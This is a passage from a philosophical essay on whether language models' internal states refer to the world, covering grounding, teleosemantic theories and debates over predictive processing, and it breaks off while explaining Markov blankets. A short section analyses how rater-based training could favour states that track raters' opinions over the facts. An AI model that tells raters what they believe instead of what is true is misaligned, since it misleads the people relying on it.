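On reference, however, the S-model would easily meet the information condition, since light from real cups shaped its training data without anyone having to describe them. Whether it would meet the selection condition is less certain. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a model that receives images needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Training would probably favour a state that tracks cups, because it would help to predict what a hand feels as it closes, just as tracking the weather helps to predict the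 contents of the newspaper. The case would be stronger if the training also rewarded predictions of movements that achieved something.

In a 2026 blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention existing robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images and language combined with records of bodily states and movements. They think at least some of these models' internal states persist because those states help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result.

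SayCan, an older robot system, had roughly the opposite combination. A language model broke spoken instructions down into simple steps, and a separate controller carried them out. The robot acted in the world, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot's actions succeeded. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the body therefore added nothing to what the language model's states were about. The S-model would have a better claim than SayCan's language model to refer to cups by virtue of bodily experience, even though it has no body.

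Harnad's view is harder to apply. A sealed S-model can't pick up an apple, so it seems to lack the ability that grounding requires. But if engineers attached it to a suitable robot, it might pick one up on its first try. Either it gained grounding when they attached it, or its training had already given it what it needed and the robot only let it use this. The first answer implies that detaching the robot would make its words meaningless again.

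Cojocariu, who rejects grounding for language models, would probably reject it for the S-model too. He thinks a creature's grounding comes from having encounters one after another, from a particular place in the world, and caring how they turn out. Training in parallel on large batches of recordings doesn't provide this. But engineers could train an S-model on recordings of one person's life, in order and from her point of view. That model would lack only the concern for how things turn out, so Cojocariu's verdict would depend on the claim that something has to matter to a system for it to be grounded. Kiverstein and colleagues' abandoned instruments are already some reason to keep mattering separate from reference.

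### Lost senses, dreams and hearsay

A person could end up in much the same position as the S-model. Suppose an illness cuts off every signal from a woman's eyes, ears, skin and internal organs but leaves her able to think. She wonders whether her sister has heard about the illness. If her sister has since died, some of the woman's beliefs are now false, but they are still beliefs about her sister. It would be very odd to say that the woman stopped thinking about her sister when the last nerve failed, and equally odd to say that she stopped gradually over the following weeks.

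The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), distinguishes the claim that a thinker must have senses now from the claim that it must have had them at some time. The woman is a counterexample only to the first claim. Her case is consistent even with Harnad's view of the basic 1,000 words, because he writes that they "have to have been directly grounded", which is a requirement about the past.

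Chalmers also rejects the weaker claim. He argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that can think without ever having had senses. Such a being might do mathematics. He admits that its thinking would be limited, since some thoughts, such as thoughts about how red looks, seem to depend on sensation. The argument removes one reason for saying that language models can't think, but it doesn't establish that they do.

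A pure thinker that can do arithmetic may still be unable to think about Paris, because nothing connects it to Paris in particular. So Chalmers's argument is compatible with requiring some contact with the world, at least for thoughts about particular things. Text could provide that contact if indirect contact is enough.

Someone who thinks grounding requires ongoing correction could reply that the woman's thoughts are still about her sister because she would revise them if her senses returned. But if readiness to revise is enough, a deployed language model has some of it too, since it usually changes what it says when a user corrects it.

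Dreams are a less drastic test. A sleeping woman dreams that her old school has burned down. Little of what reaches her senses can affect the dream, and none of it comes from the school. Yet the dream is about that school, which is why she is relieved to wake up and find it isn't true. In the same dream, she may talk to a stranger who corresponds to no real person, so a mind with the right history can also produce states that refer to nothing. Similarly, a language model may credit a real novelist with a book that doesn't exist. The false claim is about the novelist, but the title refers to no book.

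Knowledge by testimony shows that people can refer to things they have never encountered directly. Most of us learned about quarks and ancient cities from teachers, diagrams and books. We can think about Babylon even though nothing we do in an ordinary week would reveal a mistake in our beliefs about its streets.

Harnad accepts indirect grounding of this kind but denies that all grounding can be indirect. When sighted people tell a blind person about colours, he argues, she grounds their words in her own experience rather than theirs, and that experience gave her enough words to understand what they say. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had touch and movement. A language model trained only on text has nothing comparable, and Coelho Mollo and Millière now call this complete dependence on other people "a substantial difference from the biological case".

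Whether the difference is decisive depends on what direct experience is needed for. Harnad may be right that a listener needs it to understand a description, but Coelho Mollo and Millière set understanding aside. Reference requires a chain that begins with someone who had contact with the thing, but it isn't obvious that everyone further along the chain needs direct contact with something else.

### Ancestry and live contact

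Cojocariu grants that a causal chain connects fires to a language model's weights, but he thinks it is the wrong kind. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's retina respond, and they stop when the fly leaves. A language model's weights wouldn't change if every fire went out tonight. He calls the frog's relation to the fly causal coupling and the model's relation to fire causal ancestry. Teleosemantics became credible as a theory of creatures such as frogs and bees, and in his view it loses that credibility when philosophers apply it to a system that has only causal ancestry.

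This is a better argument for ongoing contact than the general appeal to embodiment, because it rests on a feature of the theory's standard examples that language models seem to lack. The frog's state carries information about a fly that is there now. Coelho Mollo and Millière have to stretch the information condition to cover events that happened before the model existed.

Coupling is plausible as a condition on perceiving a fly, but much less so as a condition on thinking about one. People can think about Napoleon even though their thoughts don't vary with anything he is doing now. Requiring coupling for all reference would make it impossible to think about the dead, so a coupling theory must accept causal ancestry in some cases. Its defenders then need another reason for excluding language models.

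A deployed model is also coupled to the world to some extent through its prompt. If a user types "my kitchen is on fire", it is normally because the kitchen is on fire, and without the fire the model wouldn't have entered the states that the sentence produces. An emergency operator taking a call is connected to the fire in much the same way. The connection is live, though fragile because it depends on the caller's honesty.

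Cojocariu illustrates his view with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars, and he describes the model as a map of Earth that someone has carried there. On Mars, things weigh less, dust storms replace rain, and "outside" means a lethal near-vacuum. The settlers' language adapts to these conditions because their lives depend on it. The model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air, and will until developers train a new one on what the settlers write.

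The model would probably stop suggesting fresh air if its prompt included its location, since texts from Earth contain a good deal about Mars. Even if it didn't stop, the example would support a different conclusion from Cojocariu's. A map of Earth is still about Earth when someone takes it to Mars. The advice is bad because it fits Earth and not the place where the settlers live. It is inaccurate, like the visitor's estimate after her room had cooled, but this doesn't show that the model's states have stopped being about Earth.

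He also compares language models with pictures. A photograph of a cat preserves the layout of the scene, and light from the cat produced it, yet he denies that it refers to the cat. An AI-generated picture can look the same although no such cat ever existed, and he thinks language models are like the generated picture. The comparison counts against the view that resemblance is enough for reference, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't hold that view, and a photograph doesn't use the information it carries. The analogy also fails for many particular things, such as Paris. The generated picture can't be traced to any single cat, whereas many people who had been to Paris helped write the texts from which a model learned the word "Paris".

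These examples rest on the more radical position that organisms achieve grounding in experience, before they have any language. Like Pezzulo and colleagues, Cojocariu thinks that a child's words attach to things she has already encountered, but he adds that a language model, which starts with the words, can never recover those encounters from them. As supporting evidence, he reports that in language models' vector spaces, sentences that use a word for something the speaker is encountering lie closer together than sentences that use it in general statements. He takes this as a trace that grounded speakers left in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that explanation, since they also believe that the world shapes text through people.

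Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of words. That may be right if grounding means a kind of experience, but then the dispute is about whether language models have experiences. He would still need to show that a state can be about Paris only if it belongs to something that has experiences.

### Borrowed purposes

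A separate objection to the selection condition concerns the source of selection. A frog whose detector fails goes hungry, so the world selects for a working detector. For a language model, raters do the selecting. They may well know about the world, but the model receives only a signal of how much they liked a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from theirs.

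A state can seemingly have its own content even if its purpose comes from someone else. A sniffer dog finds explosives because a trainer rewards it for doing so, and it may care only about the toy it gets. But the state that makes it sit down next to a suitcase seems to be about what is in the suitcase, whether or not anybody interprets it. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related distinction between how a state came to have meaning, which may involve other people, and whether it has any. Because the dog smells the explosives, the example addresses the objection about purpose but not the one about lack of contact with the world.

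A more specific problem is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose they are right about 950 questions out of 1,000 and always prefer the answer they believe. On those 950 questions, training would equally reward a state that tracks the facts and one that tracks the raters' opinions. On the other 50, it would favour the one that tracks their opinions. Someone could therefore argue that the function of a state trained this way is to represent what raters think.

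The same difficulty arises for animals. A frog will also strike at a small pellet, so its detector arguably represents small, dark, moving things rather than flies. A common reply is that the detector helped the frog's ancestors only when the moving thing was food. The analogous reply for raters would be that their opinions are a useful standard only because they usually match the facts. This reply is weaker, because a pellet never fed any frog, whereas a false answer that pleases a rater gets the full reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider traditional worries about a state's exact content misguided, because they see theories of content as scientific tools for explaining behaviour. But whether a model represents facts or opinions affects how it will behave on those 50 questions.

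Pretraining raises a similar doubt, since it rewards a model for predicting falsehoods as much as truths. Suppose the town's newspaper reports sunshine on every holiday, whatever the weather. The network will learn to predict sunshine for holidays. But it may still have to track the real weather, because a storm that the paper conceals on a holiday affects what the paper prints the next day. So training can select for states that carry information about the world without selecting for true statements. The reward for predicting falsehoods is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that pretraining makes a model truthful than to doubt that the model's states can refer to the world.

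The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects to relying on the later training. He argues that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure, which isn't why language models are so impressive, determined whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressiveness are separate, because some very simple animals have states with content, while a complex system might produce impressive output without any such states. This reply is fair, but on this view, whether a state has meaning depends on a part of training that may change that state very little.

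Selection can also shape the internal states of simple machines. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the 2026 post, pointed out that people also tune the controllers in ordinary machines until their internal states guide the machine successfully, and asked what the difference is. A car's cruise control, for instance, constantly compares the car's speed with the set speed and corrects any error. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that one of its states represents speed, since they don't take representation to require understanding. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a further condition, which can't be ongoing correction because the cruise control already does that.

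In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière sound less sure than their paper might suggest that theories designed for animals will suit AI systems. Many of these systems now combine a language model with external memory, search and other tools, and it is unclear whether the model, one component, or the whole running system represents Paris. They had suggested in the paper that a model might acquire temporary functions while in use, for example when a prompt pairs colour names with colour codes. If so, correction during use could sometimes create content, even though content in general doesn't depend on it.

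They also take seriously the possibility that models' states are about things for which people have no concepts. People wrote the training data, but the pressures of prediction and reward differ from those that shaped human brains, and may favour states that divide up the world differently. Researchers would then need to change such a state and see how the model's behaviour changed before they could tell what the state was about or whether it was accurate.

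## Whether predictive processing explains contact with the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière took their account of reference from theories about selection. Predictive processing seems to offer another account, since its proponents hold that prediction errors keep a brain in contact with the world. If they are right, a system that stops receiving such errors may lose that contact. But Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark, two of the philosophers who have done most to develop the theory, disagree about how much contact a predictive brain has in the first place.

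### The footprint in the snow

A brain can check its predictions only against its sensory input, not against the world itself. Hohwy argues that reducing the mismatch between predictions and input over time should still normally bring the brain's estimates of the world close to the truth.

He calls such a brain "self-evidencing", a term he adapts from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. Suppose a householder sees a footprint in the snow and concludes that there was a burglar, because that is the best explanation. Her evidence for the burglar is the same footprint that the burglar explains. This circle is harmless until someone suggests that hoaxers made the print. She can't answer by appealing to the burglar, because the footprint is her only reason for believing in him. She needs independent evidence, such as a broken lock.

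A brain's only evidence is its sensory input, and it has nothing independent to check that input against. Hohwy concludes that an "evidentiary boundary" separates the brain and its input from the causes of that input, which the brain can only infer. The brain therefore can't rule out that a deceitful scientist is producing everything it senses. Hohwy accepts this, and thinks that anyone who rejects this kind of scepticism must also reject predictive processing.

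Prediction errors still give the brain feedback from the world beyond the boundary, and Hohwy even describes a system that minimises them as "supervised directly by the truth". "Directly" seems too strong, since on his account the brain gets this feedback only through its input, and a perfect hoax would leave the householder with no errors to correct. But her inability to rule out a hoax doesn't show that she lacks contact with the burglar. If a burglar made the footprint, her belief comes from a real burglar, whether or not she can prove it.

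### Errors from the senses and from text

According to Hohwy, the human brain is secluded "in exactly the same sense" as a rudimentary predictive system that has only a few levels and barely carries information about its surroundings. More levels and faster processing can improve a system's predictions, but they don't take it past the boundary.

Hohwy's point seems to apply to language models during pretraining, though he was not writing about them. Pretraining compares a predicted token with the actual one, never with the event the text describes. Similarly, a visual system compares a predicted pattern of activity with the actual one, never with the object that reflected the light. On his account, then, errors from text and errors from the senses differ in source and richness, but not in kind.

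Perceiving the world and learning from text can still differ greatly. A network trained on text learns about an event through a writer, who may have been mistaken or lying. The senses also give a person several sources of information about the same object, so if she doubts her eyes, she can reach out and touch it. The network can only learn from what different people wrote about the object.

A person can also choose what to sense next, which a network in pretraining can't do. Hohwy's householder might suspect a burglar and then go to the window to look for footprints. But Hohwy thinks looking only gets her more evidence of the same kind. Someone who accepts Hohwy's view could therefore say that text is poor evidence about the world, but could not claim that sensory errors give a brain access to things themselves while errors from text do not.

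### Clark's answer and Anderson's objection

Clark thinks Hohwy makes the mind too isolated. In a passage Hohwy quotes, Clark insists that we perceive "(precisely) the world", and that the brain's inferences are how we perceive it. In *Busting out*, Clark (2017) argues that having a predictive brain does not imply having a mind confined to the skull. He argues that predictive brains can be parts of larger circuits, and that knowing contact with the world consists partly in having a body and acting.

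When someone feels for a light switch in the dark, the movements of her hand are, on Clark's view, part of her contact with the wall. Hohwy could reply that she learns where the switch is only from the signals her hand sends back. Both descriptions fit everything that happens, so it is hard to see what experiment could decide between them. Hohwy admits that such an abstract dispute is difficult to settle.

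If Clark is right, a passively trained network lacks part of what constitutes contact with the world, however informative its prediction errors are. But his claim is about knowing contact, and it doesn't by itself imply that a person lying motionless can't think about the switch.

The philosopher Michael Anderson, in *Of Bayes and Bullets*, shares Clark's aims but thinks that Clark falls back into Hohwy's position. In his 2016 book *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark described the brain as an "action-oriented engagement machine", yet he also wrote that a system has direct access only to its own sensory states. Anderson suspects that Clark relies on two sources of content, predictions from inside and sensory signals from outside, and that Clark expects the signals to provide contact with the world. But the signal that travels up the hierarchy is only a prediction error.

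When the thermometer reads 4 degrees higher than the visitor expected, it could read 24 or 14, depending on whether she expected 20 or 10. She therefore can't work out the room's temperature from the error alone. Anderson concludes that errors can affect what we perceive only by changing the predictions, so the predictions determine what we perceive, as Hohwy thinks.

This may be less of a problem for Clark than Anderson suggests, because the prediction and the error together determine the reading. Anderson considers an answer like this, but he thinks it means that neither signal has content of its own. He would rather look at what the whole system does than ask how much each signal contributes.

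Anderson thinks that Bayesian processes in the brain may only adjust the settings of a system that acts. He compares them to a computer used in artillery. The computer takes in where the shells landed and returns adjustments that someone worked out in advance using Bayesian methods, and the gunners change the angle of the barrel. The computer has no beliefs about the target. On Anderson's "guidance theory", a percept is of a particular thing if an agent uses it to guide action with respect to that thing.

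Anderson also thinks Hohwy makes the boundary look inevitable by comparing the brain to someone alone in a dark, sealed house who hears tapping outside. Real perceivers move, and the changes in their sensations as they move give them much more information than a single image would. Anderson also asks why our access to the world should end at the nerves, when the chemicals at the nearest synapse are even closer.

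That question is a good reason not to treat the sensory surface as the limit of what we perceive. But it doesn't rule out deception, because moving about only produces more input, which a deceiver could also supply. Anderson asserts that a theory of knowledge that leads to scepticism contains a mistake somewhere, but he says that he isn't arguing for this, and he doesn't try to refute scepticism. Hohwy accepts the sceptical conclusion, so Anderson's assertion gives him no reason to change his mind.

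### Content from structure

Anderson points out that neither Clark nor Hohwy had offered a detailed theory of content, which would explain what makes a state about one thing and not another. Hohwy had sketched one in his 2013 book *The Predictive Mind*. In *Chapter 8* (2014), a commentary on that book, the philosopher Alex Kiefer explains the idea with the example of someone who mistakes a dog for a sheep at night. The brain guesses "sheep" because that guess reduces prediction error at the time. It is a misperception because it makes prediction worse in the long run, for example by giving the person false beliefs about where the sheep are.

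This would make correction central to representation, since nothing would count as a misperception unless it led to prediction errors later. But Kiefer objected that some misperceptions never lead to later errors, and Hohwy mentioned the simpler case of a person who dies immediately after misperceiving something. Kiefer suggested that a misperception need only raise the risk of future errors. Hohwy found this tempting, though he thought the distinction between actual and possible errors needed much more work. On the revised view, it matters what errors would follow if input continued, whether or not it does.

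Kiefer and Hohwy's later paper, *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (2017), relies more on structure. A map represents a town because its marks are arranged like the streets and someone can use this likeness to find their way. A dot on the map stands for a church because of its place among the other marks, even though it doesn't look like a church.

Kiefer and Hohwy think that the functional role of a state in a generative model, meaning its relations to other states, determines what the state is about. A "dog" state, for example, leads the brain to expect barking, and becomes more or less likely depending on whether the setting is a farm or a city street. The state will usually also vary with the presence of real dogs, but they regard that as an effect of successful representation, not as what makes the state a representation. Selection-based theories instead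 start from the information that a state carries.

Kiefer and Hohwy look for the source of content inside the system mainly because people can imagine things. Someone can plan a route through a place that doesn't exist, and no causal connection to that place could give the plan its content. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that a generative model primarily represents possible worlds, and represents the actual world as a special case when the system perceives and acts.

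A model would therefore keep its content when input stops. The relations among a person's mental states don't disappear when she enters a dark, silent room, so her "dog" state is still about dogs. The same would hold for a language model after training, if it had learned the right kind of structure from text. Kiefer and Hohwy add that a system needs sensory input to start representing anything, but this requires only that it had such input in the past.

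Kiefer and Hohwy's account also seems to differ from Coelho Mollo and Millière's on the network that has a trained model's weights by chance. The two networks' states have identical functional roles, so if role is enough for content, the random network's states have content too, even though nothing in the world shaped them. Kiefer and Hohwy could avoid this by making past input part of what content is, not just part of how it normally arises, but then role alone would no longer determine content.

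### Measuring misrepresentation

If a model represents whatever world fits its structure, it is not obvious how it could ever be wrong. Kiefer and Hohwy answer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the D in the formula for free energy. It measures how far one probability distribution, q, departs from another, p:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) × log₂[q(x)/p(x)]

The sum runs over all possible states x. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because each term is weighted by q, swapping the two distributions usually changes the result.

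In one of their examples, a dog is either out for a walk or in its pen. To put numbers on it, suppose that according to a brain's generative model, the dog is out 10 per cent of the time. The brain hears a faint bark, which the model gives a probability of 0.6 if the dog is out and 0.2 if it is in the pen. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the walk and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the pen, so by Bayes' rule the probabilities should be 0.25 and 0.75. But the brain only approximates Bayes' rule, and it settles on 0.75 for the walk and 0.25 for the pen. The divergence is then:

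D(q ‖ p) = 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.25) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.75) ≈ 0.79 bits

This is internal misrepresentation, a mismatch between the brain's conclusion and what its own model implies. The brain can reduce it without further input. Revising its conclusion to a probability of 0.5 for each state would reduce the divergence to about 0.21 bits, and revising it to 0.25 and 0.75 would reduce the divergence to zero.

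External misrepresentation is the divergence between what the model implies and how things are. Suppose the owner has changed her routine, and the dog is now out on 90 per cent of the occasions when its bark sounds like this. The model's probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 diverge from the actual 0.9 and 0.1 by about 1.72 bits. The brain's original conclusion, which misapplied the model, diverged from the facts by about 0.13 bits. So the brain's conclusion would become less accurate if it were brought into line with the model.

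Kiefer and Hohwy expect the internal measure to track the external one over time, because sensory input keeps correcting the model. This is plausible while input continues. Without new input, a system can still work out more carefully what its model implies, but it can't discover that the owner has changed her routine. On this account, the model would still be about the dog without new input, but it needs that input to remain accurate.

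Both measures concern probabilities, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a particular belief is true. If the model learned the new routine exactly, the guess that the dog is out would still be wrong one time in ten.

### Whether the framework fixes content at all

Resemblance may be too weak to determine what a model represents, as Kiefer and Hohwy need it to. Krzysztof Dolega, in *Moderate Predictive Processing*, takes up the philosopher William Ramsey's point that any map or model has the same structure as a great many things. If two towns had identical layouts, for instance, the marks on a map would not determine which town it represents. That would depend on how people made the map or where they use it, and these facts are not part of its structure.

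Dolega also asks what the higher levels of the hierarchy represent. Since each level predicts the activity of the level below, a high-level state might represent a dog or only activity elsewhere in the brain. Hohwy had offered an answer in his exchange with Kiefer. Sensory input changes quickly, and a brain can often predict the changes only by modelling a slower cause behind them. A state that tracked a cause too near or too far would lead to more errors in the long run.

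That is a good reason to expect some states to track dogs and not just patterns on the retina. It would also support the earlier claim that a network might predict a town's newspaper by tracking the weather. But good prediction doesn't guarantee that a state corresponds to anything. Dolega points out that if two features of an environment regularly occur together, a brain may wrongly infer a single cause behind both. This mistake will produce few prediction errors as long as conditions stay the same. He thinks such cases are likely to be exceptions, since an organism that is seriously wrong about its surroundings probably won't survive long.

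Wiese (2017), in *What are the contents of representations*, agrees that the theory's general mathematics does little to settle what brain states are about, but he thinks that particular models, the mechanisms they propose for abilities such as attention, and the hierarchy itself narrow down the possibilities. Dolega worries that this may identify only a general type of content, for example that certain levels process shape. He discusses adding a state's history or its role in successful action. Either might help, but the addition would then provide much of the explanation of how the state is connected to a particular thing.

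In *Are generative models structural representations?*, Marco Facchin doubts that anyone has shown that generative models represent by resemblance. He examines an argument by Paweł Gładziejewski, whose definition requires a structural representation to resemble its target in structure, guide action towards it, and be able to guide action even when cut off from it. The system must also be able to detect when the representation is wrong. So this definition doesn't require continuous input.

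Gładziejewski argues that generative models have the right structure to resemble the world because researchers can describe them as graphs, in which points stand for things and lines for the relations between them. Facchin replies that a graph is a mathematical object, whereas the structure that resembles the world would have to be something physical in the brain. Artificial neural networks, which are rough models of the brain's machinery, don't obviously contain such a structure. Each connection in such a network helps store many memories, and each memory depends on many connections, so individual connections don't match individual things. Patterns of activity might match them instead, but someone would have to show that they do.

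Facchin goes further in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*. He examines a simple robot "brain" that predicts its input and acts to make some of its predictions come true. He argues that no part of it represents anything by the standards that defenders of representation accept. One standard is that a representation must be about something definite in the outside world, such as a dog, rather than "dog or sheep" or a dog-shaped image on the retina. He thinks the robot has a practical mastery of how its movements change its sensations, such as how an object's image grows as one approaches it.

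If Facchin is right about the robot, a system can minimise prediction errors from the world without having any state that is about the world. Continuous correction would then not be enough for referential grounding, though it could still be necessary. He thinks the result probably extends to more complex predictive systems, but that is harder to establish from one simple robot.

### Controlled hallucination

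The description of perception as a "controlled hallucination" has led to a separate dispute. In *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, Clark (2019) explains the phrase by saying that perception seems to depend mostly on expectations. He sometimes thinks it would be better to call hallucination a kind of uncontrolled perception, which makes it clearer that ordinary perception is the successful case.

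In *Reality is not a controlled hallucination* (2026), the philosopher Evan Thompson criticises a bolder version of the idea, which holds that reality itself is the hallucination. He credits the neuroscientist Anil Seth with popularising it and traces it back to Helmholtz. Thompson objects to equating what we perceive with the content of a model in the brain, not to predictive models of what the brain does. He argues that perception involves the whole animal and its surroundings, so locating it in the brain is like locating flight inside a bird's wings.

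The introduction to Thompson's article adds that the bolder version undermines itself, because if reality is a hallucination, so is the theory. Jan Westerhoff, in *"Reality is a controlled hallucination" is not incoherent*, divides this charge into a problem about existence and a problem about knowledge. The first is that a brain has to exist before it can produce a model of the world, but if the world is that model and the brain is part of the world, the brain would have to produce itself. The second is that scientists learned about the brain through perception, so if perception is a fantasy, it is unclear why anyone should trust their evidence for the theory.

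Westerhoff replies by giving up realism. On his view, we know the brain, like tables and chairs, only as it appears in the model. He also holds that scientific theories provide models for intervening in the world, not descriptions of it.

People who say only that perception is a controlled hallucination can give a less drastic reply. They can distinguish the brain from someone's perception of it, just as a camera is distinct from the picture it takes of itself in a mirror. They can also say that scientists' perceptions of brains are good evidence because the senses control those perceptions. Hohwy's sceptic would ask how they know that, but could ask the same about any theory that rests on observation.

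Westerhoff's reply would also weaken the case against language models. The premise that prediction error connects minds to the world is supposed to describe how brains really work. If theories don't describe the world, nobody can use this one to show that brains have a connection to it that language models lack. Engineers could still use the theory to build machines that respond to correction.

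## How well supported predictive processing is

In the disputes about content and contact, philosophers mostly assume that brains work by minimising prediction error. Some scientists and philosophers doubt this, or doubt that anyone has made the claim precise enough to test.

People who debate predictive processing don't all have the same claim in mind. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, complain that people confuse the free energy principle and active inference with a family of theories about the brain. The free energy principle and active inference together give a broad account of how organisms control their behaviour. The theories about the brain include predictive coding, the proposal that cortical areas exchange predictions and errors. An objection to the broad account may therefore not apply to the theories about the brain, and vice versa.

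### The dark room

A dark, silent, empty room is very easy to predict. If brains only minimise prediction error, it is unclear why anyone would leave one. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), consider this a serious challenge to theories that claim to explain the whole mind. Hunger doesn't obviously explain why people would leave, because hunger in such a room is predictable too. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there and correctly predicting that he will get hungrier and then die.

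Friston answers that the dark room is surprising because people don't expect to be in dark rooms. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) explains that surprise always depends on the agent's model, and that natural selection can build expectations into that model, such as having enough water and sugar. If a model gives an hour in the dark a probability of one in a thousand, spending an hour there carries about 10 bits of surprise, no matter how little changes in the room.

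But the agent could also remove the surprise by learning to expect the dark. The answer works only if some expectations resist revision, which the theory allows if they have high precision. If an animal expects its body to be at 37 degrees with a precision of 99, and a signal with a precision of 1 indicates 35, the estimate falls only to 36.98. Nearly all of the error remains until the animal warms itself.

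Sun and Firestone doubt that human motives are this rigid. Someone who predicts that she drinks when she is thirsty will still refuse water if it is unsafe, or if she is fasting or on hunger strike. One could add these exceptions to the prediction, but with enough of them the prediction would only describe what she does, without explaining it.

Sun and Firestone compare this with Noam Chomsky's objection to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he proposed that they were reinforcing themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing. Sun and Firestone argue that one can similarly explain giving to charity by a prediction that one will give to charity, and that no behaviour could count against such a theory.

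Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that precision changes with experience and circumstances. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than her expectations about her body. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths may lower that expectation after enough bad results, so that the goal becomes an ordinary belief. They say the theory makes "highly testable claims" once someone has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, because everything else must then follow from minimising error in the long run.

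Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, rely more on curiosity. An agent that minimises error over a long period has a reason to gather information now, even if this brings more surprises for a while. Suppose food is in one of two cupboards and the agent doesn't know which. Opening one resolves one bit of uncertainty, while sitting in the dark resolves none. Researchers have used expected free energy, which rewards this gain, to predict eye movements.

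However, the reward for learning disappears once there is nothing left to learn, and people still replay songs they know by heart. Sun and Firestone make this point in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, and add the case of a terminally ill patient who takes the trip she has always wanted, though she has little time left to use anything she learns. They also imagine the room with a thermostat and a drip that supplies everything the body needs, and most people would still want to leave it.

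Their best new example is a pessimist who predicts that she will drink too much tonight and asks her friends to stop her. If predictions worked like goals, this one should make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, should help her drink. A defender could say that she has a second, more precise prediction that she will stay sober. But she doesn't seem to believe she will, and it is hard to see what the second prediction adds to saying that she wants to stay sober.

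Built-in expectations explain why an animal leaves a dark room to eat. This explanation isn't circular, because physiologists can find out which temperature or sugar level a body maintains without first watching how the animal behaves in dark rooms. Nobody has a comparable way to discover a prior expectation of reading poetry. The further the theory goes beyond bodily needs, the more it depends on expectations that theorists infer from the behaviour they want to explain.

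The dark room is also a problem for the idea that minimising error keeps a mind in touch with the world. Someone who stayed there and came to expect nothing else would make almost no prediction errors but would know less and less about what was happening outside. Low prediction error is evidence of a good model only if the input is varied enough to reveal the model's mistakes.

### Whether any result could count against it

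The complaint about charity applies more widely. Friston and his colleagues have argued from a theorem in statistics that any behaviour is approximately optimal under some set of prior preferences. Miłkowski and Litwin argue in *Testable or bust* (2022) that this makes the framework a modelling tool that can accommodate anything, including things that never happen.

One example is a female cricket following a male's song. On the usual account, signals travelling up from her ears carry information about the sound. A predictive theorist can relabel those signals as errors about the male's position, and the signals coming down as predictions. The evidence for the first account then becomes evidence for the second, without any new findings about crickets.

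*Unification by Fiat* (Litwin and Miłkowski, 2020) directs much of its criticism at precision. The term has an exact mathematical meaning, but researchers have also used it to explain attention, trust, feelings of confidence and how much something stands out. Unless a model specifies which signals have become more precise, and at which level of the hierarchy, it can't explain why a person feels one of these things and not another.

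Work on schizophrenia shows how this flexibility can be a problem. Most people looking at the hollow side of a mask see an ordinary face, presumably because they strongly expect faces to bulge outwards. People with schizophrenia are less prone to this illusion, which suggests that their expectations are unusually weak. Hallucinations suggest the opposite, that expectations are strong enough to override the senses. Some researchers reconcile the two by proposing weak expectations at low levels and strong ones at high levels. Litwin and Miłkowski object that in standard predictive coding each level communicates only with its neighbours, so a strong expectation at the top would have to act through the weak ones below it. Predictions in these models also suppress activity, whereas the proposal requires them to increase it.

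They do praise these models for making predictions that experiments can refute. Later studies found that patients learn regularities in visual scenes normally. This finding fit the models poorly, and researchers called for revisions.

Another problem is treating a result as support because the theory can accommodate it. In the rubber hand illusion, a person watches someone stroke a rubber hand while her own hidden hand is stroked in time with it, and she begins to feel that the rubber hand is hers. Limanowski and Blankenburg (2015) compared nine models of how communication between brain areas changes during the illusion. In the best model, signals from sensory areas to an area that combines vision and touch became stronger, which they interpreted as support for predictive coding. Litwin and Miłkowski reply that ordinary combination of the senses would explain this just as well. They also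 show how predictive coding could have accommodated the patterns in the other models.

Suppose one theory gives each of the nine patterns a probability of 1/9, while a rival predicts only the pattern that the researchers found. The result is nine times as probable on the rival theory, so it is evidence for the rival even though it is consistent with both.

One reply is that every young research programme attracts careless applications. Another is that many people use predictive processing as a set of tools, without claiming that it explains everything. Litwin and Miłkowski partly sympathise with the second reply, but they think each model built this way still has to be coherent and compete with alternatives. Seth and colleagues likewise call the free energy principle a framework, whose value lies in the testable hypotheses it leads to. In the most recent defence, *The phantastic organ*, Friston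 and Parr (2026) emphasise that predictive coding generates hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology.

In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston also explains what he means by saying that a brain behaves "as if" it had a model. He compares this to treating the moon as a sphere, which is exactly right for calculating its orbit but useless for choosing a landing site. He argues that, at a suitable scale, neural activity can be described exactly as inference. But if the description follows from the mathematics of any system with the right kind of boundary, it can't show that brains have a special connection to the world. The pendulums that Kiverstein and colleagues discuss also fit a description of this kind.

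### Boundaries drawn with statistics

This boundary is a Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for networks of variables. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables that, once known, make the rest of the network irrelevant to predicting it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains the concept with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour who hears the alarm may telephone.

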